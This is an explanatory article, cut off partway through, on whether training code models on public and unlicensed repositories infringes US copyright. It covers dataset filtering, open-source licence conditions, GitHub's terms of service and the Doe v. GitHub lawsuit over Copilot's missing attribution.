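# Copyright and the training of code models: is learning from unlicensed code infringement, and what would a ruling mean for software workers?

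## What does training on code copy, and what does copyright protect?

A code model is a large language model trained on source code, alone or with other text. Programmers use code models to finish a line, write a function or carry out a whole task described in plain English. Model developers take much of the training data from public repositories, whose source code anyone can read online, whether or not they may reuse it. Many of these repositories are on GitHub, a hosting service that Microsoft owns.

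US copyright law treats a computer program as a literary work. The copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce, adapt and distribute the program, and anyone else who does so without permission infringes unless the law excuses it. Training a code model involves a great deal of copying. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a suit by programmers against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding assistant. According to the complaint, the companies trained Copilot on billions of lines of code, including code from "all available public GitHub repositories". By the time the case reached the appeals court, only narrower claims about missing attribution and breach of contract remained.

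People in this debate use "unlicensed" in two ways. The word can describe published code whose owner has attached no licence, so that all rights stay reserved by default. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes adapting models to the small programming language Pharo, left out every repository without a licence file for this reason. The word can also describe a use that goes beyond what the owner has permitted, even if the code has a very generous licence. For example, many open-source licences let anyone copy the code on condition that each copy includes the author's name and copyright notice. If a company copies the code and drops the notice, its use is unlicensed even though the code has a licence.

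### How developers build a code model

Most companies that train code models never release the data. The AI company Hugging Face is an exception. In 2026 it released *The Stack v3*, an open dataset of source code, with a full account of how it made the dataset.

Building a training set starts with a list of repositories and a program that downloads them. Hugging Face's crawler fetched one snapshot each of 224 million GitHub repositories, finishing in August 2025. The snapshots contained 43.9 billion files. The company kept only a record of the existence of 28.3 billion of these, which were images, oversized files, or files in formats that the software could not identify.

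Next, a tool reads files with names such as LICENSE, COPYING or README and assigns any licence it finds there to every file in the same folder and the folders below. Hugging Face then removed the files whose licence was not permissive. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, allows almost any reuse if notices are kept. Hugging Face kept the permissively licensed files and those for which the tool had found no licence. This excluded code whose owners had granted rights on strict conditions but included code whose owners had granted none. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article on the release, warns that the public has no right to reuse the unlicensed files.

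When Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow built the first version of The Stack in 2022, licence filtering cut 28 terabytes of code to 3, according to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*. Other developers filter by quality. For *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a research team did its own crawl of GitHub, kept only repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and filtered out low-quality files. It also added a batch of Nvidia's data from which Nvidia had already removed code without a permissive licence.

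Public code contains many duplicates, which developers also remove. Hugging Face grouped files that overlapped by an estimated 70% or more and kept one from each group, preferring the repository with the most stars. The file it kept was not necessarily the original author's copy. Further filters removed machine-generated files and blobs of encoded data, and another model replaced names, passwords and email addresses with placeholders. Some developers also remove licence notices. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, stripped the licence headers from the top of each file. Removing these notices raises its own legal issue, because a separate statute protects them.

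The training version of The Stack v3 contains 15.9 terabytes of text from 173 million repositories. Before a model can use the text, a program splits it into tokens, short pieces such as `return` or an opening bracket, and gives each one a number. Hugging Face counts about 4.9 trillion tokens in the dataset, or roughly three characters per token.

A model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of code, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. It then repeats the process with the next stretch of code. After enough repetitions, the model gives a high probability to `len`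 or a number after `for i in range(`. It also picks up much subtler regularities, which is why it can write code that nobody has written before. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of how copyright applies to AI training, describes the aim as generalisation rather than simply memorising the training data.

### Three places where copying may occur

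Building a training set involves copying. Developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert them and save filtered versions. The Copyright Office finds that these steps "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", and most of the companies and organisations that sent it comments agreed or did not dispute this. Developers then copy the set again to fast storage for the training run, during which the program loads it piece by piece. Deleting everything afterwards does not undo the copying. Because developers copy whole files of code, including comments, an owner has little trouble showing that the copied material included something protected.

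It is much less clear whether the model is itself a copy. Nobody can read source code in a file of weights. But some models can output a training example word for word, or nearly, when the user has not supplied it in the prompt, and the Copyright Office reasons that in such cases the weights must contain the example in some form. The statute's definition of a copy is broad enough to include such weights, because it covers any fixed object from which someone can perceive the work with the help of a machine. A JPEG file, for example, is a copy of a photograph even though it holds only coefficients.

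Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argued the other way in its comments to the Office. It pointed out that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes and its training images about 80,000 gigabytes, and that no compression could fit all those images into the model. This rules out a model that contains all its training data, but not one that contains a few thousand often-repeated files.

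Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, make a better objection in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. Researchers who extract training text from a model usually prompt it with part of that text, or already know what they are looking for. They point out that an encrypted PDF holds all the information in the document but, if nobody has the key, is arguably not a copy of it. They add that the person who writes the prompt does the copying, like a viewer who presses "record". The comparison with an encrypted file seems fair for a passage that only a determined researcher can extract, but poor for a function that a coding assistant produces in response to an ordinary request. The Copyright Office's position is that copying a model's weights infringes only where the model has retained substantial protected expression, so the answer depends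 on the model and the work. This matters a good deal for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because each download would be a further copy.

Outputs are the remaining place. Software researchers sort copied code into four types, which Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, apply to the output of code models:

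- exact clones, identical except for spacing, comments and layout;
- renamed clones, in which someone has changed the names of variables or functions but kept the structure;
- near-miss clones, with some statements added, removed or altered;
- semantic clones, which do the same job with different code.

A semantic clone copies only what the program does, which copyright does not protect. The legal status of the other three types of clone depends on which parts of a program copyright covers.

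### What copyright protects in a program

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 102(b)) denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the author describes it. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1880 case about a book that taught a bookkeeping system. The Supreme Court held that copyright in the book did not cover the system. Others could use Selden's system and publish forms for it, as long as they did not reprint his explanations.

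*What Is Copyrightable in Software?*, a law review article (Duan, 2026), sets out three statements that cannot all be true: computer code is copyrightable, methods of operation are not, and computer code is a method of operating a computer. Duan rejects the third, or at least considers it incomplete, because code also contains things that make no difference to the machine and exist for human readers, such as comments, spacing, the names of certain variables and the order in which a programmer lists subroutines. Duan classes these as expression, and anything that affects the program's output, the order of its instructions or the contents of memory as a method of operation, which anyone may use.

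A small Python function shows the difference between what copyright protects and what it doesn't. The function sorts a list by going through the items from left to right and moving each one back until the item before it is no larger.

```python
# Seat each latecomer among the guests already in order.
def seat_guests(row):
    for i in range(1, len(row)):
        guest = row[i]
        j = i
        while j > 0 and row[j - 1] > guest:
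            row[j] = row[j - 1]
            j -= 1
        row[j] = guest
    return row
```

| Part of the function | Does copyright protect it? |
|---|---|
| Sorting by insertion, as a technique | No. It is a method, and anyone may write their own version. |
| The comment on the first line | Yes in principle. The computer ignores it and the wording is the author's own, though a court might find one sentence too slight. |
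| The function's name, `seat_guests` | Probably not. Other parts of a program call the function by this name, so it has a job to do, and it is only two words long. |
| The variable name `guest` | Weakly. Any other name would work as well, but one word on its own is very little. |
| The names `i` and `j` | No. Programmers everywhere use them for counting. |
| The loops, comparisons and assignments | No. They are the steps of the method. |
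| The indentation | No. Python uses it to tell which lines belong to which loop. |
| `j -= 1` where `j = j - 1` would do | Hardly. It is a choice of style, but with about two options. |

The entry about `j -= 1` is a case of merger. When an idea can be expressed in only one way or a handful of ways, copyright protects none of them, because protecting them would create a monopoly on the idea. The same reasoning applies to the body of the function, since there are only so many ways to write an insertion sort in Python. Two programmers working independently will produce nearly the same lines.

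Courts can analyze larger programs with the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, laid down in *Computer Associates v. Altai* in 1992. The court describes the program at several levels, from its general purpose through its modules and algorithms down to the individual lines. At each level it filters out whatever copyright does not cover: ideas, choices dictated by efficiency or by outside constraints such as hardware or compatibility, and material in the public domain. It then compares only what is left with the defendant's program. For the sorting function, that would be the comment and perhaps the name `guest`. If a code model wrote the same ten lines with a new comment and `item` in place of `guest`, the court would have nothing to compare.

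A program of ten thousand lines contains far more choices of this sort, so more remains after filtration. Even so, protection for functional works tends to be what lawyers call thin. It covers only literal or near-identical copying, as Haviv and colleagues explain, while a novelist can also object to a close paraphrase.

The law is less settled than the table suggests. The First Circuit, in Boston, rejected the *Altai* test as misleading and applied section 102(b) directly. The Federal Circuit went the opposite way in 2014, in Oracle's suit against Google over parts of the Java programming platform. It held that lines of code could qualify for copyright even if they were functional, because their authors had had many alternatives to choose from. The Supreme Court decided that case on fair use in 2021, assuming "purely for argument's sake" that the code was copyrightable. Under the Federal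 Circuit's approach, a court might include the function's name and some of its structure in the comparison, unless merger excluded them first.

This disagreement matters for judging the output of code models. The usual detectors of copied code begin by deleting comments and spacing, which Duan thinks copyright protects most securely. In the Copilot suit, the programmers' lawyers called the differences between Copilot's output and their clients' code "cosmetic" and stressed that the two were functionally equivalent. If Duan is right, they had it backwards, because copyright protects the cosmetic parts of code and not its function. Under the Federal Circuit's reading, the lawyers' argument is much stronger.

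### The order of a US case

An owner who sues for infringement has two things to show: ownership of a valid copyright, and copying of original, protected parts of the work. Only then does the defendant need an excuse. For AI developers the main one is fair use, the US defence that excuses some copying without permission, and it is for the defendant to prove it. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to consider at least four factors:

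1. The purpose and character of the use: whether it is commercial or educational, and whether it is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work, since courts guard a novel more closely than a work of facts or function.
3. The amount that the defendant used, and how important that part was to the work as a whole.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

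Judges weigh the fair use factors together, so a defendant can lose on one and still win the case. They also consider each use separately. In 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, the Supreme Court held that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. The Copyright Office concludes that the different uses of a work in building and running an AI system also need separate consideration. A court could therefore find that a developer's copying for the training set was fair use, but that an output reproducing somebody's file was infringement.

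## Does a repository's licence, or its absence, permit training?

A copyright licence is permission that an owner gives in advance. If that permission covers what an AI developer did with the code, the developer has not infringed and does not need to argue fair use. Otherwise, fair use is the developer's only defence. How far the permission goes depends on whether the repository has no licence, a permissive licence, a copyleft licence, or a licence that makes the source public but does not permit certain uses.

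### Code without a licence

When a repository has no licence, only the owner may reproduce the code, distribute it or make derivative works from it, as GitHub explains in *Licensing a repository*. Programmers nevertheless often treat code on a public page as free to take. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 34% of GitHub repositories had no licence file.

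The owner of code with no licence has the simplest argument against an AI company. The company copied the file, the owner had given nobody permission to copy it, and there are no licence terms to interpret.

The best reply is that publishing the code gave permission. US law recognises an implied licence where circumstances make it reasonable to expect that the owner means others to use a work. Fontana (2013), then a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, made this case in *Post open source software, licensing and GitHub*. GitHub exists to help people copy and improve each other's code, so anyone who puts a project there must expect copying. Programmers had also been swapping code without notices since the 1980s. Fontana suspected that most owners who leave out a licence, if they think about it at all, want to share on very generous terms.

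But Fontana also doubted that the implied licence would cover commercial use, or much beyond developing the software. Training a commercial code model goes well beyond that. Someone who published a hobby project in 2013 can hardly have expected it, and although someone publishing one today may well expect it, that doesn't mean they agree to it.

### What GitHub's terms of service allow

Owners who publish code on GitHub give some permission even without choosing a licence, because they accept the site's terms of service. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, has compared the November 2020 and April 2026 versions, which differ greatly on training.

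Under the 2020 version of GitHub's terms, users let GitHub store and display their code, and copy it where needed to run the service, which included "improving the Service over time". The terms gave GitHub no right to use the code for anything else. These terms were in force when Copilot came out. GitHub could argue that Copilot improved the service, but Copilot is a separate product that also works on code that has never been on GitHub. The programmers who sued over Copilot accused GitHub of breaking its own terms (Butterick, 2022, *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot*), and their contract claims are still pending.

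Under the version of GitHub's terms that took effect on 27 April 2026, users explicitly grant GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, the right to copy their content to train AI features and the affiliates' own models. Users receive no payment, and they cannot opt out for code in public repositories. They can remove the code, which ends the licence unless somebody has forked the code (made their own copy on GitHub). The terms have no rule for a model that GitHub has already trained on the removed code.

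This grant does not extend to other AI companies. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) makes clear that its affiliates do not include outside model providers. Ordinary users receive a much narrower licence to view public code and copy it by forking within GitHub, which does not cover a company that downloads repositories to train a model elsewhere. The 2026 terms add that they do not restrict "lawful access to or use of" public repositories by third parties, but that leaves open whether a given use is lawful.

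Another clause applies to companies whose products have at least 700 million monthly users. If such a company collects GitHub content to train a commercial model, it gives up any terms of its own that would stop GitHub from collecting public data from its sites. This arrangement between platforms does not give anyone copyright permission from the people who wrote the code.

The permission GitHub gets from its users does not cover all the code it hosts, because users can license only what they own. Linux kernel developers submit their changes by email, and some may never have opened a GitHub account. If somebody else uploads a copy of their work, that person's agreement with GitHub does not bind them. GitHub's terms make the uploader responsible for having the necessary rights, but this does not give GitHub a licence if the uploader lacks them.

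GitHub made a second change in the same month. Since 24 April 2026 it has trained models on data from Copilot sessions on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless the user opts out. According to GitHub's announcement, this data includes prompts, suggestions that the user accepts or edits, the code around the cursor, comments, file names and the structure of the repository. The Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning as stored on its servers, but it can train on a private file that Copilot reads while somebody works on it. The permission comes from the Copilot user, so a freelancer on the free plan who works on a small client's private code may be licensing code that belongs to the client.

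### Conditions and promises

When code does carry a licence, an owner suing for infringement has to show that the copier broke a condition, which is a term that limits the permission itself. Someone who ignores a condition is copying without permission. Other terms, called covenants, are separate promises, and breaking one is only a breach of contract.

The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading case on how this applies to open source. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that made DecoderPro, a free program that let model railway hobbyists program the chips in their trains. Its licence let anyone copy and modify the files "provided that" they marked their changes and met some further terms. Matthew Katzer and the company Kamind copied parts of the files into a competing commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description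 of the changes.

The trial court thought the licence was so broad that leaving out the credits was at most a breach of contract. That was close to a defeat for Jacobsen, because contract damages compensate for a loss, and both sides accepted that the loss might be impossible to calculate when the software was free. Jacobsen needed an injunction, an order to stop, which was easier to get for copyright infringement than for breach of contract.

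The Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial court, because under California law the words "provided that" usually signal a condition. The court also found that an author who charges nothing can still have an economic interest to protect, since credits lead users back to the original project, where some of them help improve it. It sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the injunction.

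The Federal Circuit heard the appeal only because the suit included patent claims, and its reading of copyright law does not bind the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit decided a case about a program that played the computer game *World of Warcraft* on the user's behalf, which broke the game's terms. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), the court found no infringement because the program neither copied nor altered the game's software. A breach infringes copyright only if the user exceeds the licence's scope in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights.

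Training always requires copying, so a repository's owner can easily show that it involves an exclusive right. It is harder to show that the model's developer exceeded the licence, which depends on when the licence's conditions apply. Most open-source licences impose their conditions only on people who distribute the code.

| Licence | When its conditions apply | Do they reach a private training copy? |
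|---|---|---|
| MIT | "All copies or substantial portions" must include the notices | Arguably yes, if the developer strips the notices |
| BSD | On redistribution, as source or in compiled form | No |
| Apache 2.0 | On giving copies or derivative works to others | No |
| GPL version 3 | On "conveying" the program, which means passing copies to others | No |
| AGPL version 3 | As for the GPL, and also when users interact with a modified version over a network | No, but they might reach an online service |

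### Permissive licences

The MIT licence allows anyone to "deal in the Software without restriction", including to use, copy and modify it. That wording easily covers copying a file into a training set and running a program over it. *MIT No Attribution*, a variant described in Choose a License, GitHub's guide to licences, makes the same grant without requiring notices to be included, so it gives a developer all the permission needed to train on the code.

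The ordinary MIT licence requires copies to keep its notices, and some developers remove them when they clean the data. An owner could argue that a stripped file in a private dataset therefore falls outside the licence. This reading follows the text, but it would let an owner sue over a file that nobody outside the company ever saw. Owners have a stronger claim if the model outputs a substantial part of the file to a user without the notice. That is why the Copilot suit concentrated on attribution. According to Butterick, the 11 licences it covered, including MIT, Apache and the GPL, all require credit to the author.

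### Copyleft and the derivative-work argument

Version 3 of the GPL lets anyone make and run copies of the code without conditions, so long as they do not pass them on. A company that trains on this code in-house therefore has permission to copy it, which it lacks for code without a licence. Copyleft licences have a reputation as the most dangerous to train on, but this is wrong for the copying itself.

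Developers worry more about whether the GPL covers the finished model. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes a work based on a GPL program must license the whole work under the GPL and provide its source. The argument is that a model trained on GPL code is such a work, because training turns code into weights and the Copyright Act's broad definition of a derivative work includes any form in which an earlier work may be recast, transformed or adapted. On this view, a company that releases the model must license it under the GPL and provide its source, which might include the training data.

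Some developers have chosen their training data in case a model counts as a derivative work. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe the data for a Dutch language model. They assumed that a model could be a derivative work because the data influences the weights and models sometimes memorise parts of it. They therefore left out text under licences that forbid derivatives or require the same terms for them, which excluded Wikipedia. For code they accepted only Apache, MIT, BSD and the Unlicense, which gives up nearly all the owner's rights. They present this as caution while the law is unclear, not as a finding about what the law is.

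Training a model on GPL code does not necessarily make the whole model subject to the GPL. A derivative work has to contain some of the original's protected expression, and something computed from a work may contain none. For example, a table of how often each word occurs in a novel depends entirely on the novel but does not infringe its copyright. However, a model that can reproduce a particular GPL file may contain a copy of that file.

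The duty to share also applies only when someone passes the work on. Most of the strongest code models run on their owners' servers, and users receive only the output. Version 3 of the GPL expressly excludes use over a network from its definition of conveying. The AGPL, a stricter licence written for online services, extends the duty to network use, but only for modified versions of the program, so a copyright holder would first have to persuade a court that the model is one. The argument that the duty covers models therefore mainly affects companies that publish their weights, even though the licence is meant to encourage sharing.

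Fair use would also defeat the argument, because the GPL's conditions come with a permission that a developer whose copying is fair doesn't need. If the copyright owner won, the usual remedies would be damages and an injunction against further infringement. A court would be unlikely to order the developer to publish its model under the GPL, though the developer might offer to do so in a settlement.

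The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers Apache 2.0 incompatible with version 2 of the GPL, which would mean that nobody could lawfully distribute a program that combines code under the two. If models were derivative works of their training code, a model trained on both kinds of code could not satisfy both licences. A copyright owner could use this conflict to press for a settlement, but a judge might see it as a reason to doubt that the licences were meant to apply to models in this way.

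The organisations that defend these licences have objected to Copilot without endorsing the derivative-work theory. In 2021 the Free Software Foundation called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" because it required non-free software and ran as a remote service. The Foundation invited papers on whether the training infringed copyright, among other questions. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects and enforces the GPL, went further in 2022. It stopped hosting its projects on GitHub and urged others to leave, as Programmer DD reports in *Why the Software Freedom Conservancy Is Abandoning GitHub Over Copilot's AI Training*. The Conservancy had asked Microsoft why it had not trained on the source of Windows and Office if any code was fair to train on, whatever its licence. This is a good question about Microsoft's motives, but the company could answer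 that those programs are trade secrets and that fair use does not oblige anyone to publish them.

### Source-available and non-commercial licences

Source-available licences let companies publish their code while withholding certain uses, usually to stop competitors from selling it. Their terms vary so much that each licence has to be read separately. The Elastic License forbids offering the software to others as a hosted service. Training on the code does not do this, so the licence arguably permits it. The Business Source License allows copying, modification and testing but not use in production, unless the owner adds permission. To object to training under this licence, the owner would have to argue that training a commercial model counts as production use even though the program never runs.

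Licences that allow only non-commercial use are clearer. A company that copies the code to build a product it will sell goes beyond what the licence permits, and because it has made copies, this would be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The owner's claim is then nearly as strong as if the code had no licence.

An owner can also expressly forbid AI training, but the effect depends on the wording. "You may copy this code for any purpose except training" limits the permission, so training would infringe unless it is fair use. "You agree not to train on this code" looks more like a promise, which binds only people who accepted it. A promise could still help the owner if training is fair use, because fair use is a defence to infringement and not to breach of contract. However, federal copyright law may override a contract that tries to provide the same protection as copyright.

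Code under either wording would no longer be open source as defined by the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences. Its definition rules out licences that discriminate against a field of activity, such as AI training. The Initiative's separate 2024 definition of open-source AI calls for developers to release detailed information about their training data, but it does not settle whether they needed permission to use that data.

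The Software Freedom Conservancy pointed out in July 2026 that the permissive MIT and BSD licences let people who redistribute the software add their own terms. A repository with a stricter licence may therefore contain files that anyone can get elsewhere on easier terms.

### When the label is wrong

All of this assumes that the licence on a repository is reliable. Jewitt and colleagues tested part of that assumption by tracing 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a Hugging Face model trained on it and a GitHub program that used the model. The chains involved 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 programs. In the chains where the dataset, model and program were all labelled MIT, Apache or BSD, they looked for the full licence text and a copyright notice, both of which people are expected to pass on under these licences.

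| Labelled as permissive | Number | Has the licence text | Has the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Programs on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Copyright notices were seldom passed on, even when the original documentation was complete. Of 2,104 links from a properly documented model to a program that used it, only 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's copyright notice. Of 58 links from a documented dataset to a model, 16 preserved the notice.

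Jewitt and colleagues call this "permissive washing" and warn that reuse without the required paperwork may fall outside the licence. The warning seems too strong for the simplest case. An owner who labels a dataset "MIT" has publicly stated what others may do with it, and would have trouble suing someone who relied on that label. The gap between the two platforms is also partly due to the method. The researchers took Hugging Face labels from a field that the uploader fills in, but worked out the GitHub labels by scanning the files, so the GitHub programs in the sample were bound to contain some trace of a licence. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so the audit covers an unusually well-documented minority.

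The results do show how easily an author's name is lost when work changes hands. Without the name, it is harder to spot a more serious problem, which is that people copy code into another repository and put a new licence on it, sometimes deliberately and often through carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues mention earlier research that found the same problem in datasets, called "license laundering", where copies carried more permissive labels than the datasets' creators had intended.

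A training set limited to permissively licensed repositories can still contain GPL code. If someone copies a GPL file into an MIT project and deletes the notice at the top, a filter that reads each repository's licence file will discard the original and keep the copy. Removing duplicates afterwards doesn't help, because the original is no longer there to match against. The same thing can happen without any deletion when a project includes someone else's library in a subfolder with no licence file of its own, and the filter applies the outer project's licence to everything in it.

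The person who put the MIT licence on the parser had no right to give that permission, so the developer never received it. Copyright infringement in the United States does not require intent, and good faith affects only what the developer may have to pay. A developer could catch some of these cases by grouping near-identical files before filtering and discarding any group in which one copy has a stricter licence. But that would also discard much properly licensed permissive code, since GPL projects may lawfully include MIT code. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would have to find out who published the file first, and the earliest surviving copy on GitHub is not always the original.

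## What did the programmers' lawsuit over GitHub Copilot decide?

The best-known lawsuit over a code model is about missing names and notices. On 3 November 2022 Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer, and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in the federal court for northern California on behalf of programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub. The programmers alleged that Copilot and the OpenAI model it then ran on, Codex, sometimes gave this code to other people without the credit its licences required. The judge let them sue as "J. Doe" because strangers had sent their lawyers threats, and the case became *Doe v. GitHub*.

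On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the programmers' main claim. The court did not decide whether training on public code infringes copyright or is fair use, because the complaint did not include a copyright infringement claim.

### What the complaint left out

In 2022, GitHub offered a menu of 13 licences to anyone creating a repository. Two of them, CC0 and the Unlicense, let others reuse the code without giving credit. Butterick and Saveri sought to represent everyone in the United States who had put code in a public GitHub repository under one of the other 11.

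The programmers' first examples of copying were small. Given the opening of a function that tests whether a number is even, Codex produced an answer that matched an exercise in *Eloquent JavaScript*, a textbook by Marijn Haverbeke. The output included the book's test lines and a comment with two question marks where the reader has to work out the result. The function was so simple that it would have made a poor infringement claim, but the question marks made it fairly obvious where the answer came from.

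The complaint contained about a dozen claims, and many lawyers were surprised that ordinary copyright infringement was not among them. The law firm Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024) attributes this to the licences, which already let anyone copy the code on generous terms, so the programmers could not make some of the claims that other owners have made about training data. This is a good explanation for why they did not claim infringement over the training copies. It is less convincing for Copilot's output, where a missing notice could break a condition of the licence, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*.

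The programmers had other reasons to avoid an infringement claim. Their lawyers argued in the complaint that fair use is a defence only to infringement, so it could not defeat the claims they did bring. The owner of a US work must also register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few open-source programmers register their code. Courts have generally not required registration for claims about missing notices.

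### What section 1202(b) forbids

The main claim rested on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. It protects copyright management information (CMI), meaning the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work. Without the owner's permission, nobody may:

1. intentionally remove or alter CMI;
2. distribute CMI, knowing that someone has removed or altered it;
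3. distribute a work or copies of it, knowing that someone has removed or altered the CMI.

The owner must also show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would help cause or conceal an infringement. So a person who accidentally crops the photographer's name out of a photograph has not broken this law.

The programmers could argue that the companies had broken this rule at either of two stages. On the input theory, a model developer breaks it by removing CMI while preparing code for training, for instance by deleting the licence header at the top of each file. On the output theory, the violation comes when the model gives a user matching code without the CMI. The input theory fits the word "remove" better, because someone deletes text from an exact copy of the file. But that copy usually stays on the company's own computers, so the code's author may struggle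 to show any harm. The harm is easy to see under the output theory, but it is hard to identify an act of removal.

### The $9 billion estimate

A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation of section 1202, without proof of loss. In the complaint, the lawyers used the lower figure to estimate the companies' liability for Copilot's first year or so. They assumed that each of the 1.2 million users GitHub reported in June 2022 had received one unlawful output, and they counted three violations per output: the missing name, the missing copyright notice and the missing licence terms.

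| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful outputs | 1,200,000 users × 1 output | 1,200,000 |
| Violations | 1,200,000 outputs × 3 | 3,600,000 |
| Minimum damages | 3,600,000 violations × $2,500 | $9 billion |

The figure of one output per user was a guess, because nobody had counted the outputs. The lawyers could defend it as low, since GitHub itself had estimated that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions contained a long match with the training data.

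Counting three violations per output is harder to defend. In 2007 a federal court in Pennsylvania considered a photographer's claim that the Associated Press had distributed a picture without its copyright notice. The judge counted the distribution as one violation, even though more than a thousand subscribers received the picture. Copilot answers each user separately, so each output would probably still count, but it is hard to see why one output should count three times. The estimate falls to $3 billion at one violation per output, and rises to $90 billion at three violations per output and the maximum damages per violation.

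An estimate that can vary so much has little value as a forecast, but it helps explain why both sides fought so hard over the definition of "remove". The estimate also depends on somebody being able to collect, and the programmers soon had trouble showing that Copilot had copied any of their code.

### Judge Tigar's rulings

Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023. According to the law firm Finnegan, the dismissed claims included fraud, negligence, unfair competition and breach of GitHub's privacy policy and terms of service, and the judge allowed the programmers to rewrite most of them. He let the programmers proceed with their claims that the companies had removed copyright management information (CMI), distributed code without it and broken the open-source licences.

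Tigar also ruled that the programmers could not yet seek damages. Article III of the Constitution requires anyone suing in federal court to have standing, meaning an actual injury or a real risk of one. None of the programmers had shown that Copilot had reproduced their own code. The risk that it might was enough to seek an injunction, but not damages.

In June 2023 the programmers filed a new complaint with examples of Copilot reproducing code that some of them had written. This solved the problem with damages, at least for those programmers, but the examples were not exact copies. Their lawyers had also written that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often" a modified one. In January 2024 Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims because he read the section as covering only identical copies. He also dismissed the claims for negligence, unfair competition, unjust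 enrichment and interference with business relations, because he found that federal copyright law overrides them.

Judges developed this "identicality" requirement, which does not appear in the statute, in cases unrelated to AI. In 2020, a federal court in Los Angeles rejected a claim by a jeweller who accused a competitor of imitating its engraved rings. The judge reasoned that the competitor had removed no CMI because it had not made identical rings and then removed the engraving. Other judges, including one in Texas, refused to add a requirement that Congress had not written.

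The programmers tried again, this time citing research on how often language models reproduce their training data. Tigar did not think the research showed that Copilot would reproduce their code exactly, and in June 2024 he dismissed the claim for good.

A losing party in a federal case normally cannot appeal until the whole case ends. Tigar made an exception on 27 September 2024 because he considered identicality a "controlling question of law" on which district judges disagreed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces Early Appeal in First AI Copyright Suit From Coders*. On 19 December, the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the appeal, Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025) reports. *Do As I Say, Not As I Code* (Germano, 2025) notes that the rest of the suit was on hold in the meantime.

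### The arguments on appeal

The programmers argued that neither the words of section 1202(b) nor its purpose requires an identical copy. The practical argument for their reading is that a rule requiring one is very easy to evade. Someone who takes a file, deletes the author's name and renames one variable would escape liability, although the author loses as much credit as if the copy were identical. This is a particular problem for code, since renaming every variable takes a few seconds and doesn't change how the program works.

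Four organisations of authors and publishers supported the programmers: the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers, the News/Media Alliance and an international association of scientific publishers. They filed their brief in April 2025, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI lawsuits. The case mattered to their members because a rule made for code would also apply to books and newspapers. A chatbot that repeated an article with a few words changed would escape this kind of claim too.

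GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that someone must have removed copyright management information from an existing work, and that output which merely lacks a notice does not meet this test, however similar it is. They did not rest their case on identicality, a requirement that one of their briefs called a straw man. They also argued that the programmers had no standing and that the input theory was not part of the appeal.

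Several groups that often disagree with large technology companies took their side in this case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, and Public Knowledge filed a joint brief. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, the EFF's account of the result, describes the suit as an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The EFF worried that section 1202 would become a general right to attribution, which US law has never given programmers. Authors Alliance (2025), a group for authors who want their work to circulate widely, accepted that the section covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations.

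Saveri, Young and Butterick (2025) denied in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* that they wanted a new right of attribution. The licences already required credit, so they argued that they were enforcing terms the companies had ignored. But section 1202 does not make every breach of a licence a violation. If a licence demanded credit for anything "inspired by" the code, a court would not treat a missing credit as a violation just because the licence required it.

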